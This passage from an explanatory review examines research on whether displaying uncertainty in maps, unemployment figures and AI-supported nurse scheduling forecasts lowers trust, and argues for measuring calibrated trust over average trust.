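A study of maps seems to contradict these findings. Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, showed 161 Americans six maps each, on subjects such as crime, housing and health. Each state had a circle whose size showed the state's value. For 79 participants, the circles were also sharp or blurred, and a legend explained that more blur meant more uncertainty. The data were real, but the researchers invented the uncertainty. On each map, about 70% of the states had the same level of uncertainty, which was low, moderate or high.

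Participants rated how well 12 adjectives described each map, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score. Maps that showed uncertainty had 63% lower odds of a higher score. If a map without uncertainty had an even chance of reaching a given score, one that showed it would have about a 27% chance. Trust was lowest when most states had high uncertainty.

When most states had low uncertainty, trust did not differ significantly from trust in the plain maps, and Srivastava and colleagues describe such maps as neutral for trust. The evidence for this is thin. The estimated odds were 39% lower, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 73% lower to 39% higher, so a substantial loss of trust is still possible.

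The ratings of individual adjectives resolve much of the apparent conflict with the earlier research. Ratings fell most for words about the data, such as "error-free", "correct" and "accurate". Ratings for "fair" and "honest", which are about the mapmaker, did not change significantly. The review by Dries and her co-authors covered only trust in the source, so it does not contradict a study in which people mainly lost trust in the map.

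The maps lost more trust than the unemployment figures did when those figures came with a range. The legend may be one reason. It described the most uncertain estimates as "based on smaller or more variable samples" and gave no numbers, so it was more like the verbal statement in the unemployment experiment than the range. Another may be that the researchers deliberately made the uncertainty extreme. They note that a cartographer with such poor data for most of the country might decide not to draw a map.

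### Nurses' confidence in their decisions

Confidence in one's own decision is different again from trust in a number or a source. In Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 16 staff at one hospital tried out software that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and how many will be absent. Twelve of them were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up the rotas. All 16 used three versions and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7:

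- With only a forecast line, average confidence was 5.00.
- With a 95% prediction interval around the line, it was 3.94.
- With the interval and a comparison of past forecasts with what had happened, it was 4.44.

Only the difference between the first two versions was statistically significant. People always saw the third version last, so practice may have helped them feel more confident with it.

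People's confidence was not significantly related to how well they did, but with 16 people, the study could not rule out a fairly strong relationship. The researchers also measured performance with three questions that people could answer without looking at the interval, such as which days had the most absences. They did not test whether anyone drew up a better rota.

The staff found the intervals hard to read. When asked which days had the most uncertain forecasts, many picked the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest. Their average scores for questions about uncertainty were between 0.28 and 0.50 out of 1, compared with at least 0.94 for identifying days when the rota needed changing. A note in the software explained the band, but people who read it still made the mistake.

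These planners' lower confidence probably came more from confusion than from a justified sense that the forecast was less reliable than it looked, because most of them could not tell which days were the uncertain ones. Their scores on a questionnaire about trust in the system barely changed, from 4.97 without the interval to 4.80 with it.

Some participants also couldn't see what to do with the information. One experienced planner said that knowing the program was uncertain was not much use. The same planner later suggested arranging extra staff on days when the forecast of absences was uncertain, which is the kind of decision this information should inform. In this study, confusing viewers was a bigger problem than losing their trust, which matches what Hullman's respondents worried about.

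### When less trust is the right response

In *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (ASU News, 2026), Srivastava says that people who see uncertainty "don't interpret it as honesty. They interpret it as unreliability." But the legend on the maps said that a blurred circle meant a less reliable estimate, so people who rated those maps as less accurate and less error-free had understood them correctly. They also did not consider the mapmaker significantly less honest. It would have been more worrying if they had rated a map of very poor data as highly as one of good data.

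Van der Bles and her co-authors similarly say it is reasonable for people to trust a number less if they had not realised it was uncertain. Whether they should depends on what they had assumed. Suppose trusting the unemployment figure means believing it is within 50,000 of the truth. If the range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 is a 95% confidence interval, there is about an 83% chance that it is. Someone who had thought it almost certain should now trust the figure less, but someone who had put the chance at 60% should trust it more. People who see a weather forecast without an interval often expect larger errors than the forecaster does, so an interval should increase their trust.

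Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a display works. A better measure is whether people trust good data more than bad data. Van der Bles and her colleagues tested this in their second experiment by halving or doubling the range. If readers took all three ranges as 95% intervals, the chance that the number was within 50,000 of the truth would be over 99% for the narrow range, 83% for the original and 51% for the wide one. Yet the width of the range had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. People trusted the number slightly more with the narrow range than with the original, but their trust with the wide range did not differ significantly from either.

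By this standard, the blurred maps did better than the ranges, because people trusted the maps less as the data got worse. One likely reason is that each participant saw maps with all three levels of uncertainty and could compare them. In the unemployment experiment, people saw only one range and could not tell whether it was wide for a figure of that kind. A forecaster could help by adding a comparison, such as the usual size of the error.

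However, people in the map study may have found blurred circles unpleasant or badly drawn whatever they represented. To separate that reaction from an understanding of the legend, researchers would need to show another group the same blur with a different meaning.

Trust can also change when the data stay the same. *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* (Hu, Endert and Xiong, 2026) compared static humidity forecasts with interactive ones that contained the same information, and people trusted the interactive ones more. A designer who aimed only for trust could therefore gain it by adding interactive controls to a poor forecast.

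Stable trust isn't always a good sign either. The BBC article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, but the range around the new figure, 3.7% to 4.1%, included the old one. Readers who saw the range had reason to wonder whether unemployment had risen. The researchers asked readers whether the figure was trustworthy, not whether they believed unemployment had risen, so the experiment can't show whether the range kept readers from drawing an unjustified conclusion.

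Questions with correct answers would be more informative than ratings of trust. Researchers could ask how likely the unemployment figure is to be within 50,000 of the truth, or pay people to decide whether to act on it. Ratings taken after a single message also don't show how trust changes later. In one study that *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes, people lost less trust in a government representative over disappointing vaccine results if they had heard about the uncertainty at the start.

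A loss of trust can still do harm. A reader who sees a few blurred circles may dismiss the whole map, including the states with good data. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend designing for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the forecasts are, rather than for as much trust as possible. In their study, planners with calibrated trust would rely on the forecast on some days and arrange spare staff on others.

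The loss of trust is also a problem for the chart maker. Srivastava said in the same interview that if uncertainty makes people trust a map less, "there's no reward for including it". That is true for a mapmaker who wants people to believe the map, but the reader benefits from knowing which estimates are weak. Competition makes this conflict worse. One of Hullman's respondents said that politicians would not accept charts with uncertainty because other analysts never described it, which made the more careful work look less valid. In the map and unemployment experiments, each person saw versions with uncertainty or versions without it, but not both, so the results do not show how much trust a careful analyst loses when a rival's chart has no error bars. If a statistical office or newspaper required error bars on every chart, its analysts would at least not lose trust to colleagues who left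 them out.
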